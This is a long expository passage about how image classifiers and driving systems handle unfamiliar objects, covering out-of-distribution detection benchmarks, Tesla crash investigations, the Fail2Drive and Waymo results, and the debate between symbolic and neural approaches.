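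*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested the conflict more directly. It compared 31,807 photographs from 637 new categories with sketches of known objects. The photographs came from the same source as ImageNet's, so that only their categories would be unfamiliar. A detector of unknown categories should score the sketches as more familiar, but every detector did worse than guessing. The AUROC was 46% for maximum softmax probability, 40% for the energy score and 26% for the nearest-neighbour distance. In about three out of four pairs, the nearest-neighbour detector scored a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. A hay truck is less unusual than a sketch, but a detector like this could well flag it before an ordinary photograph of a machine outside the classifier's categories.

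Even a small change to an image can make a detector rate it as less familiar. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence. But one detector, which had rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the pictures from new categories, rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

Newer detectors do much better when the unknown pictures are far cases. When Hu and colleagues used the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A as the known pictures, their detector had an FPR95 of 21%, compared with 13% for ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is encouraging, but ImageNet-A has only 200 categories, and the threshold was set on the difficult pictures. A developer would normally set it on ordinary pictures, and the detector might then reject many more of the difficult ones. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution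 Detection* (2026) runs a similar test with ObjectNet's photographs, which are closer to the hay truck because they show real objects in unusual settings.

Training a network to be less confident about unfamiliar objects can also make it worse at recognising hay trucks. In outlier exposure, developers add pictures of objects outside the known categories to the training data, and train the network to divide its probability evenly among the known categories for those pictures. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most unknown categories, but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of known objects by more than ten points.

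A detector can also flag the hay truck as unfamiliar even though the classifier recognises both the hay and the truck. The classifier may divide its probability between "haystack" and "truck", and the detector treats the resulting low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on the classifier's scores had an AUROC of only about 60% when distinguishing ImageNet pictures with several correct labels from pictures of unknown categories.

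A more practical goal is to flag the images the classifier gets wrong, which Yang and colleagues call failure detection. The detector should flag the hay truck if the classifier answers "haystack" and accept it if the answer is "truck". By this standard, maximum softmax probability beat all eight more elaborate detectors in every comparison. With sketches as the known pictures, its AUROC was 77%, compared with 71% for the energy score and 47% for the nearest-neighbour distance. It still misses errors the classifier makes with high confidence, which are the most dangerous.

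### After a flag

If there is time, the system can pass the picture to a person. A traffic survey can wait for someone to look at an unfamiliar truck, and Hein and colleagues give the example of a doctor checking a diagnosis. A self-driving car has to act at once, but it can slow down, leave more room and rely more on other sensors such as radar. None of this requires the right label, and some driving software detects obstacles without using categories.

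Developers can also save flagged pictures for retraining. A detector that flags both unknown categories and unusual trucks is useful for this, as long as someone then sorts the pictures. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that different kinds of shift call for different interventions. A picture of a hay truck only needs the existing label "truck", while a new kind of vehicle may need a new category.

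The rarer unfamiliar objects are, the more false alarms a detector raises for each one it finds. Suppose a traffic camera photographs 10,000 vehicles a day, one of which is a hay truck, and the detector accepts 95% of ordinary vehicles as familiar. Even if the detector never misses a hay truck, someone has to check about 500 ordinary vehicles for each hay truck, and may stop paying attention. Accepting 99.9% would reduce the false alarms to about ten a day, but the detector would then miss more hay trucks.

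A false alarm can make a car brake for no reason in front of other traffic. At ten pictures a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce one every two seconds on average. The software could wait until it has flagged several pictures in a row, but at 50 miles an hour the car travels 22 metres for every second it waits.

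## Recorded failures on the road

The hay truck is hypothetical, but a few real incidents are similar. In 2021 and 2022, Tesla drivers filmed their cars' displays showing the wrong objects, and in 2016 a Tesla drove into the side of a truck without braking. So many of the known examples involve Teslas probably partly because the cars show the objects their software has detected on a screen, where anyone inside can film a mistake.

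### Two mistakes on a Tesla's display

In 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, on a highway at over 80 miles an hour. Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021) describes the owner's video, in which the car's display shows traffic lights streaming out of the truck ahead. The truck was carrying real traffic lights, all switched off, and the car never tried to stop for them.

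This incident is almost the reverse of the hay truck example. The software recognised the load, but showed it as a series of lights standing along the road. A classifier that labelled every object perfectly could still make this mistake, because whether a traffic light applies to a driver depends on what is holding it up. The mathematician Max Little guessed that the training data had contained no such scene, and took it as a sign that more data alone won't make cars fully autonomous. The video doesn't show whether his guess was right or why the car kept going. The software may have ignored the lights because they were off, or for some other reason.

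The second incident dates from August 2022. According to the AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Misidentified On-Road Horse-Drawn Carriage*, a Tesla's display showed a carriage as a truck, then as a car, and also as a person following a car. The OECD's *Tesla FSD AI Misclassifies Horse-Drawn Carriage as Truck During Test Drive*, an automatically generated summary, says nobody was harmed. The two entries differ on whether the car was running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system.

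If the software had no category for carriages, this was a semantic shift and none of its labels could have been right. In that case, "truck" was a fairly good answer, since it put a large vehicle in the correct place on the road. The changes of label are more worrying because trucks and pedestrians move differently, so software that predicts movement from the label would keep changing its prediction.

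### The 2016 crash in Florida

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 miles an hour near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway. Neither the driver nor the software braked. The car hit the side of the semitrailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver.

The popular explanation of the crash comes from a Tesla blog post of June 30, 2016, which said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Next Web, 2016). A day later, DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky. If so, the crash resembles the hay truck example in that the software failed because of how a familiar kind of vehicle looked.

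The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for more than a year and did not adopt this explanation. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) notes that the sun was high and behind the car, and that a witness said glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered pictures from the car's camera, but none from the crash, so nobody could check whether the trailer had blended into the sky. They concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

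*Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains the design of the automatic emergency braking, which required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's classifier relied on a large set of pictures of the backs of vehicles, and the side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. On a test track, a 2015 Tesla and a 2015 Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed the emergency braking in their cars up to the 2016 models for crossing traffic.

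Recognition did fail in a narrow sense, because a classifier trained on the backs of vehicles encountered one from the side. That view may have been as far outside its training distribution as a hay truck is for a classifier trained in a city. But a better classifier might not have saved the driver, because the radar would also have had to report the trailer. The crash is better evidence of what engineers left out of the system than of how neural networks generalise.

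In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield, and the car driver for relying on Autopilot and not paying attention, which Autopilot's design allowed him to do. The statement doesn't mention the camera. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and during that time it detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

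What happened inside the camera software is still not public. NHTSA asked Tesla how the system recognised and classified objects in crossing collisions, but the answer is blank in the published copy of Tesla's reply.

### How much a single case can prove

One recorded failure is enough to refute the claim that a system handles every load it meets, but not to estimate how often the system fails. For that, we would also need to know how often similar cars met similar objects without trouble. This is hard to learn from uploaded videos, because few people post one when the display correctly shows a truck.

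Even when the mileage is known, the rate can't be estimated precisely from one event. Tesla's blog post compared one death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot with one per 94 million miles for all US vehicles. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the Autopilot figure runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The comparison was also unfair, because Tesla intended Autopilot for highways and expected a human driver to correct its mistakes.

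A case report can't identify the cause inside the network either. The carriage may have appeared as a truck because the training data contained few carriages or because the software had no such category. The software may also have classified the carriage correctly, but the display had no picture of one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need access to the software and a way to change one thing in the scene at a time.

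### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) makes controlled comparisons of this kind in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes, which average 219 metres in length. One route in each pair is standard for CARLA, and the other adds something unfamiliar to the same road and traffic. The 17 kinds of change include animals crossing the road, cars parked at odd angles, and roads completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales.

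They tested seven driving models that had learned from examples, running each three times. The table shows the share of routes that each model completed successfully:

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
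| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

*Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos* (Landymore, 2026) reports an average relative change of −22.8%. Average success fell 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. Geiger's explanation is that researchers usually test models on the same scenarios they trained them on, so "what looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization". The large drop for SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, suggests that pretraining on images and text doesn't necessarily help.

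PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though the simulator gave it the true position of every object, so its failures can't come from poor vision. Its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned a planning shortcut, which was to change lanes when there were cones. TransFuser++ made a similar mistake on a blocked road, where it correctly detected a vehicle in the way but still planned to drive on at full speed.

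For the four best models, a combined score of driving quality and success fell by an average of only 7.2% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual. But it fell by 53.6% when they needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road.

However, the result for blocked roads doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar objects. The familiar route used for comparison has no obstacle, and the models had never learned to stop and wait for the required 60 seconds, so they might also fail at a road blocked by ordinary cars. Testing them on such a road would show how much difference the hay bales make.

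Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a driver that follows hand-written rules, which succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the unfamiliar ones. It received the true state of the simulated world, and they had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its success shows that the routes can be completed, but not that rules generalise to situations their writers didn't foresee. They also caution that results in the CARLA simulator may not transfer to real roads.

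### Avoiding an object without naming it

To avoid hitting an object, a car mainly needs to know the object's position, size and speed. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. A pulse that comes back after 0.4 millionths of a second has hit something 60 metres away. Software can discard the points that belong to the road surface, divide the remaining space into small boxes and mark every box that contains points as occupied. Hay fills these boxes just as a painted trailer does. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or moving away.

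Suppose a car is travelling at 50 miles an hour, 60 metres behind a hay truck that is doing 20. The gap closes at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, so the car will hit the truck in about 4.5 seconds unless it slows down. The braking it needs to match the truck's speed in time is

a = (v_car − v_object)² / 2d

where d is the distance. This gives 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. The word "truck" appears nowhere in the calculation. If the software labelled the object "haystack" and assumed that it was standing still, the formula would give 4.2, which is hard braking. The measured speed therefore matters more than the label.

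Labels still help the software predict how an object will move and decide what is safe to hit. A plastic bag or a cloud of steam can also fill the boxes, and NHTSA says manufacturers design their classifiers to avoid braking for false targets.

According to the NTSB, the cruise control of the Tesla in the Florida crash could brake for an object that the camera detected but couldn't classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. But the car recorded no object of any kind before the crash. A trailer crossing at right angles is difficult for radar because it has almost no speed along the road and its echo can resemble that of an overhead sign.

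Better sensors help only if the software uses their data. TransFuser++, the only model in Fail2Drive with lidar, had the highest success rate on unfamiliar routes, but it still drove into large obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data, because it had learned from examples which lidar patterns to react to. A separate check that stops the car whenever its path is occupied would not depend on those examples. Gary Marcus has suggested a similar rule against hitting large objects.

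Conversely, in Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often got the orientation of an oddly parked car wrong but sometimes drove around it safely anyway.

### Collecting rare cases from the fleet

Developers can also retrain the network on recordings that customers' cars save, for example when the driver brakes suddenly, so that rare objects appear more often in the training data.

A large fleet encounters objects that a single driver almost never would. Suppose a hay truck appears once every million miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 83 years, while a fleet that drives 271 million miles would meet about 271, enough to retrain a network and test it.

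Suppose instead that there are 1,000 kinds of strange load, each appearing once per billion miles. The fleet would again have about 271 encounters, but with only about 240 of the kinds. The next strange load would have a 76% chance of being a kind the fleet had never met. Retraining would then help only if learning about some strange loads also prepared the network for others.

### Brittleness and crash statistics

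Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, calls collecting ever more examples "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she argues that machine learning is too brittle for uses where mistakes can kill, meaning it can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

Cummings bases her argument on the distinction between bottom-up reasoning, which interprets the world from sensory input, and top-down reasoning, which uses knowledge and expectations to fill in what is missing. If leaves cover half of a stop sign, people infer the rest. Cummings thinks that machine learning does only the bottom-up part, so it can keep a car in its lane on a sunny, well-marked road but fails when the situation is uncertain. She considers more data a poor solution because every new sensor and every new condition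 requires another large collection of examples. She wants companies and regulators to agree on certification standards before such systems reach the public.

Fail2Drive supports what Cummings says about unfamiliar situations, but gives less support to what she says about stop signs. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with textures such as snow and stickers, three of the four best models were unaffected. The fourth still detected the signs but stopped too far from the line. Cummings also cites fatal Tesla crashes as failures of computer vision, but that is at best part of the explanation for the Florida crash.

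The strongest evidence against her conclusion comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared these taxis with human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Because Waymo has to report even minor scrapes, the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

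The study covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles, according to CBT News. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did, and hitting a slow hay truck would usually be a rear-end crash.

The advantage varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash.

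Waymo's own figures, published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June. Waymo compared its crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same cities, again without freeways and adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. It had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It had about 3 of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is still too few miles to compare deaths alone, since at one death per 94 million miles we would expect only about three.

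These numbers make it hard to argue that driverless cars are too immature for public roads, at least for Waymo on city streets. They don't apply to Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which have different sensors and a human driver. They also don't refute the claim that the software is brittle. Suppose again that a car meets one hay truck per million miles, and that it hits one in ten of them. This would raise a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles to 1.38, still 66% below the human rate. A car could therefore be terrible at handling hay trucks and still be much safer than a human driver overall. Crash reports can't rule this out, because they don't record how often the cars met unfamiliar objects and avoided them.

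## The argument that defining features should be represented explicitly

People who want classifiers to contain an explicit account of what a truck is mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. A system that learns only from examples is unreliable on objects that differ enough from those examples.
2. The world contains more kinds of unusual object than any set of examples can cover.
3. All trucks share a few defining features, whatever they carry.
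4. A rule that states these features and leaves everything else open applies to every truck, including unfamiliar ones.
5. A computer can find the features in a photograph.
6. Therefore, a reliable classifier should represent the defining features explicitly.

The premise that no set of examples covers everything is hard to dispute, but the other four are more doubtful. Even if all five are true, the conclusion is too strong, because they imply only that an explicit rule would work. A network that learned the same features from varied examples might do just as well without anyone writing them down.

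### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires a "language of thought", in which symbols combine into larger structures much as words combine into sentences. They were arguing against connectionism, the theory that a network of simple connected units can explain the mind. They pointed out that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Likewise, anyone who understands "hay on a truck" also understands "a truck on hay", because both thoughts use the same parts in different roles.

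*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks can't explain systematicity, they don't have an adequate theory of the mind. If the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, they don't have an alternative to the symbolic theory. This is a serious problem for a psychologist, but a developer who only wants a classifier to recognise hay trucks could accept either kind of network.

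*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) focuses on variables, placeholders that can take any value. In "for all x, if x is a duck, then x can swim", the variable is x. Someone who knows this rule and hears that Daffy is a duck can conclude that Daffy can swim, without knowing anything else about Daffy. Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time could not learn such rules from examples. The AI researcher Walid Saba makes a similar point about quantified variables, those governed by words like "all" and "some". A rule about every x covers infinitely many cases, so no finite set of examples can replace it.

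In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Larson objects to induction itself. He argues that people often reason by abduction, which means guessing an explanation that makes sense of what they see. A person might infer a truck under the hay because hay doesn't normally travel down a road behind a cab. But Larson doesn't think deduction from written rules is enough for intelligence either, and he says nobody knows how to program abduction. His argument therefore supports the first premise but not the conclusion.

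### What Marcus proposes

Marcus, the best-known living advocate of symbols in AI, wants to combine them with neural networks, though people sometimes think he wants rules instead. As early as 1998, he wrote that researchers should not abandon connectionism, and that skills such as motor control may not involve symbols at all. In 2018, he argued that deep learning needs too much data and generalises poorly, but he wanted to add to it, not discard it. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a hybrid system that perceives the world, builds an internal model of the objects in it and their relations, and reasons about that model. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus assigned pattern recognition to neural networks, and planning and reasoning to classical AI techniques, and added that hybrids are "not a panacea".

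His favourite small example of a hybrid is the English past tense. In the 1990s, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people form irregular past tenses such as "sang" with a memory that works by similarity, and regular ones with a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. The rule works even for a new verb, as in Pinker's sentence "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev".

Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, applies the same idea to driving. The essay quotes Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, on a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Koopman says the system had no training pictures of such a thing and didn't know what it was, whereas a person would have noticed something big in the middle of the road. Marcus wants the car to have "a general, abstract rule (don't run into big things)". In symbols, this might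 be:

Avoid(x) if Big(x) and InPath(x)

The x can be a trailer in any position, a hay truck or an object without a name. The rule needs no definition of a truck, so it doesn't depend on trucks having defining features. It still needs something to detect big, solid objects, but it is a much better proposal for avoiding crashes than a definition of "truck".

### The identity task

Marcus's main evidence against ordinary networks comes from a task people find trivial, copying a binary number. In 1998, he built a network with ten input units, ten output units and ten units in between. It learned the task easily when he trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and then gave it a string of ones, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. Adding units or layers didn't help, nor did changing the order of the examples.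 In informal tests, people copied the whole number.

The cause is the way backpropagation changes the weights. For a network without any units in between, the formula for each weight is

change in weight = η · (t − y) · y(1 − y) · x

where x is the activity of the input unit, y is the output, t is the target and η is a constant that sets the size of the step. Because every training number ends in 0, the last input unit always has x = 0. The whole product is then 0, so the weights from that unit keep their random starting values. Meanwhile, the target for the last output is always 0, so training pushes that output towards 0 regardless of the other digits.

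The other outputs learn to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the last one, because the formula for its weights doesn't include the other outputs. Marcus calls this "training independence". More examples of the same kind wouldn't help either. A network trained to complete sentences like "a rose is a rose" with 999 different words would still fail on the thousandth.

The last digit was 0 in every example, so 0 was a reasonable guess, and Marcus doesn't call it wrong in any absolute sense. The network had a different inductive bias from people.

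It is less clear that this result applies to photographs. Marcus describes each input as a list of features, and an input is outside the "training space" if one of its features has a value that never occurred in training. An odd number is outside because its last digit is 1. If the features are pixels, a photograph of a hay truck is inside the training space, because nearly every pixel takes nearly every value across thousands of varied photographs. Marcus left open how well networks generalise inside the training space. The hay truck would be outside if one of the features were "hay in the load area", but a classifier doesn't receive features like that. If the classifier fails on the hay truck, the statistical problem in the two-cue example is a more likely reason than training independence.

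### Networks that solve the task

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the identity task with five-digit binary numbers. They trained networks on the 16 even numbers, tested them on the 16 odd ones and averaged the results of 100 runs. An ordinary fully connected network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, while a convolutional network copied all of them.

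The convolutional network succeeds because it uses the same weights at every position. A filter that covers three digits, for example, calculates each output as

yⱼ = a·xⱼ₋₁ + b·xⱼ + c·xⱼ₊₁

The model learns from the first four positions that b should be 1 and a and c should be 0. The fifth output uses the same three numbers, so it copies the fifth digit too, even though that digit was always 0 in training.

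Mitchell and Bowers also tried a harder task, in which a network has to distinguish three-word sequences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga", from those of the form ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The test sequences contained only new words. The fully connected version got 45% right, about the same as guessing, and the convolutional version got 100%, though there were only four test sequences. For each word, the convolutional network receives three numbers that record where the word occurs. In "wo fe wo", the numbers for "wo" are 1, 0, 1. A filter that responds to this pattern detects ABA, and the network applies the same filter to every word, so it doesn't need to have been trained on "wo".

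This refutes Marcus's view, shared by many of his opponents, that a neural network can generalise only to inputs that share features with its training examples. But his claim about fully connected networks still holds, and the 12% figure confirms it.

The result also supports Marcus's claim that networks need more built-in structure. Mitchell and Bowers chose convolution because they had worked out what the task required. They also note that in 2018 Marcus listed translation invariance, the ability to recognise something wherever it appears, among ten things a human-like mind would need from the start.

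Marcus's strongest claim in 1998 was that the built-in structure must amount to symbol manipulation. He had already considered a network that moves along the number and copies one digit at a time, and called it a symbolic program in disguise. He could say the same about convolution. Mitchell and Bowers instead describe variables and shared weights as two ways to build in the same symmetry, which makes a rule that holds for one word or position hold for all of them. Their description seems better, because if shared weights made a network symbolic, most of the image classifiers that Marcus criticises would already be symbolic and his critique would not apply to them.

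In the hay truck example, a rule with a variable for the load would build in the needed assumption that the load doesn't matter.

### A rule for trucks

Here is a simple definition of a truck as a logical rule:

Truck(x) if MotorVehicle(x) and HasCab(x) and HasLoadArea(x) and Load(x) = l

The variable l stands for whatever the vehicle is carrying, including nothing. It is "free" in the sense that the rule places no condition on its value. (Logicians use the word differently, and would say that the rule holds for every x and every l.) For the vehicle in the photograph, which we can call v, the reasoning goes as follows:

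1. v is a motor vehicle.
2. v has a cab.
3. v has a load area.
4. The load of v is hay, so l = hay.
5. All the conditions hold, so v is a truck.

Replacing the hay with gravel or pianos changes only step 4, and the conclusion stays the same. In a classifier that adds up evidence, by contrast, hay can raise the score for "haystack" above the score for "truck". The premise that a rule with variables applies to unfamiliar cases is therefore true, and it is the strongest part of the argument.

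But the program still needs to establish the first three steps from the picture, and the hay lying on the load area greatly weakens the evidence for one of them, even though the rule stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program assigns a probability of 90% to a motor vehicle, 95% to a cab and, when the truck is empty, 95% to a load area. If these are independent, the probability that all three conditions hold is 81%. If hay reduces the last figure to 40%, that probability drops to 34%.

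A developer could let a clearly visible cab compensate for a hidden load area. The program would then weigh evidence as a neural network does, but using parts of objects instead of pixels.

The definition also gives strange answers in some cases:

| Object | Answer from the rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| farm tractor pulling a hay wagon | truck, if x is the whole combination | most people would say it isn't one |
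| tractor unit without its trailer | not a truck | most people would say it is one |
| toy truck | not a truck, unless it has a motor | the right answer depends on the purpose |
| truck with its cab behind a wall | truck | the picture doesn't show that the rule applies |

Requiring the cab and the load area to be on the same frame would exclude the tractor and wagon, but also every truck with a separate trailer. Accepting a coupling in place of a load area would include the lone tractor unit, but farm tractors have couplings too. A better definition might mention what the vehicle is for, such as carrying goods by road, but a vehicle's purpose is harder to see in a photograph than its cab.

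The toy shows that even a perfect definition has to suit the task. Someone searching a photo collection for trucks may want the toy, but the software in a self-driving car should not treat it as a vehicle that could pull into traffic. Ordinary vans satisfy the rule, but the satellite project described earlier told its annotators to leave them out.

The truck with a hidden cab shows the difference between defining a truck and recognising one. The vehicle has a cab, so it satisfies the definition, but a program that treats "no cab detected" as "no cab" will reject it. A better-designed program would leave open whether the vehicle has a cab and look for evidence outside the definition, such as mud flaps, a tailgate or the height of the bed.

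### How people recognise things

If people recognised objects by rules, that would show that rules can work, though not that machines have to use them. The most famous evidence for rules comes from infants. In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues played three-syllable sequences to seven-month-olds. Some heard sequences like "ga ti ga" and others heard ones like "ga ti ti". The researchers then played new syllables in both patterns. Overall, the infants paid more attention to the unfamiliar pattern, so they must have noticed something more general than the syllables. Marcus and his colleagues proposed that infants extract "algebra-like rules" with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

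The psychologists James McClelland and David Plaut replied that the infants might have learned statistical patterns instead. They agreed that a network can apply what it has learned to new inputs only if they activate some of the same units as old ones. But if an infant's hearing already registers whether a syllable repeats the previous one, "ti ti" and "fe fe" will activate some of the same units despite their different sounds, and ordinary statistical learning can detect the pattern. They also suggested that the familiar and new sequences might share a pattern of loudness, which the researchers had not reported checking.

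The experiment is good evidence that infants can learn an abstract pattern from a few minutes of listening. It can't show whether they use a rule with variables or statistics about sameness, because either would produce the same behaviour. It also provides little evidence about how to recognise trucks, since hearing that two syllables are the same is much easier than finding a cab in a photograph.

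Irving Biederman's 1987 theory of recognition by components is more relevant to the hay truck problem. Biederman proposed that people divide an object into a few simple volumes, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, and recognise it from these parts and the relations between them. A cup and a bucket can consist of the same two parts, but the cup's handle is at the side and the bucket's is over the top. A truck might be a small brick in front of a long one, with cylinders underneath. A representation of an object as parts and their relations is called a structural description.

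To test the theory, Biederman erased sections of line drawings. People could usually still name the object if the corners where the parts meet remained. If he erased those corners instead, most of the objects became unrecognisable, even though about as much of the drawing was left. Hay that covers the joint between a truck's bed and cab should therefore make the truck harder for people to recognise. The theory supports representing parts and relations explicitly, but it doesn't require strict definitions. It is also no longer clear that only a symbolic system can use such relations, since some of the transformers tested on visual anagrams learned to do so from examples.

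The main evidence against definitions comes from philosophy and psychology. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that no single feature is common to all games. Board games, ball games and solitaire resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found the same pattern in 1975 when they asked people to list the attributes of 20 kinds of vehicle. Very few attributes applied to all of them, and the most typical vehicles, such as cars and trucks, shared the most attributes with the others. Rosch concluded that people organise categories around typical members rather than necessary and sufficient features.

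Defenders of definitions can reasonably reply that a category with a definition can still have typical and untypical members. People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they know the exact definition. But nobody has produced a definition of "truck" as good as the one for "odd number", and the table above suggests why. The premise that all trucks share a few defining features is probably false for the everyday meaning of the word. A company can still write a definition for its own purposes. Marcus's hybrid doesn't depend on this premise, because its rules can allow exceptions.

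### Cost, pixels and the bitter lesson

Writing down knowledge by hand takes a lot of work. The computer scientist Doug Lenat spent decades on a project to put common sense into a form machines could use, and people had to enter most of that knowledge as separate statements. Every new exception, such as the lone tractor unit, requires another rule, which may conflict with older ones.

Marcus answers that the system should acquire most of its abstract knowledge itself. He says he would like a general-purpose system that works out what it needs for each task, and admits that the specialised hybrids he praises don't do this. But programs can find some rules on their own. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain visual puzzles. It solved 13% of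 a difficult public set at almost no cost. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI either.

Symbols also need a connection to pixels. A reader's comment under Marcus's essay on outliers asks how he would couple the symbols to things in the world, and says the details are the hard part. The usual answer is to have a neural network find the parts and pass them to the rules. This moves the problem of unfamiliar appearance from whole trucks to their parts. That still helps, because a truck's cab looks the same whether the truck is carrying hay or gravel, so a network can learn cabs from ordinary pictures. But if the cab looks unfamiliar or is out of sight, the rules receive the wrong facts and can't correct them without further knowledge.

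Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more general objection in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Marcus quotes it, 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that building researchers' knowledge of a subject into a system helps for a while, but simpler methods with more computing power then overtake it. If he is right, writing a definition of "truck" by hand is a waste of effort.

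Marcus replied that the successes Sutton cites come from closed-ended domains and that common sense is open-ended. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, written with Belle, he again opposes the idea that scaling is all AI needs. But in 2020 he listed object classification as a closed-ended domain, along with games and speech recognition. Naming the object in a photograph of a hay truck is object classification, so by his own account it is the kind of problem on which general methods have done well. His reply works better for driving, where the car also has to decide what to do about the truck.

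The bitter lesson leaves room for some built-in knowledge. Convolution is a human idea about images, and it became more useful as computing power grew. Built-in knowledge about particular objects, such as the parts of a truck, seems to become less useful over time, unlike assumptions that apply to every image or every variable. Marcus's case is strongest when he asks for these general assumptions to be built in.

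### How the predictions have held up

Marcus's essay on outliers predicts that an entire industry will collapse because neural networks fail on anything far enough from their training examples. He also wrote in 2020 that systems without structured internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2", a 2019 language model. GPT-2 had answered "seventeen" when asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined. By December 2026, the industry had not collapsed, and current models were far more capable than GPT-2.

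The best test of his views on unfamiliar situations is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. At the launch, as Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported, every AI model scored under 1%. The scores then changed very quickly:

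| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the May score, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize for the 70.3%. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one step to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

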